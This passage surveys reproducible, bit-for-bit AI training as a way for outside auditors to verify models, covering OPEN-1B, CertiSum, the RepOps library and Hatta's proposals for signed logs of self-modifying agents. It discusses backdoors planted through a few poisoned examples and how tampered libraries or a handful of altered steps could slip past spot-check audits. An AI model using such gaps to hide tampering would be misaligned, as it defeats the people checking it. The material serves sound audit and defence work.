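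*DASH* (2026) describes repeating a run on the same equipment as increasingly standard in industry. Fixing the order of the sums in one important part of the calculation can reduce that part's speed by up to 37.9 per cent, but DeepSeek wrote its own repeatable versions of the main calculations for its V4 models and reports little loss of speed. Companies repeat runs mainly to find mistakes. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a method of debugging large training runs by aligning them bit for bit.

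An outside auditor will usually have different hardware and so needs more than this. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any single training step, bit for bit, on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary PC processor. They published the training data, regular copies of the weights and a hash for every step. The training took about a month on 48 GPUs, and repeatability made it about five times slower than a normal, well-optimised run.

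The overhead of reproducible training is falling. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (*CertiSum*, November 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 200 steps and got identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. Their method computes sums exactly, so the order of addition no longer affects the result. In tests on AMD chips with larger inputs, it made each step take 12 to 60 per cent longer. But 200 steps is a small part of a full training run, which took 80,957 steps for OPEN-1B.

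Repeating the training corresponds to a reproducible build, and it has the same limits. It can reveal that the developers secretly used other data or altered the weights afterwards, but not whether the published data is harmless. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor, and OPEN-1B was trained on about 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), far more than anyone could read.

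The auditors also all use the same calculation library, RepOps, which belongs to Gensyn, the company that trained OPEN-1B. If somebody had tampered with RepOps, every auditor could reproduce the tampered results. A second, independently written library that gave the same bits would bring the check closer to DDC. Exact sums should make such a library easier to write, since its authors wouldn't have to copy the order of every addition. Nobody appears to have tried this as a test for backdoors.

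For agents that change themselves, Hatta proposes a signed log of every modification, including changes to training code and any data the system generates. The system should also remain repeatable after each change, which Hatta describes as an open research problem.

Hatta considers it unrealistic to demand that outsiders repeat a whole trillion-parameter training run at 2026 prices, and suggests that they repeat only parts of it. This would catch widespread cheating but could easily miss a small change. If an attacker altered ten steps, someone who repeated a random 1 per cent of the steps would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.
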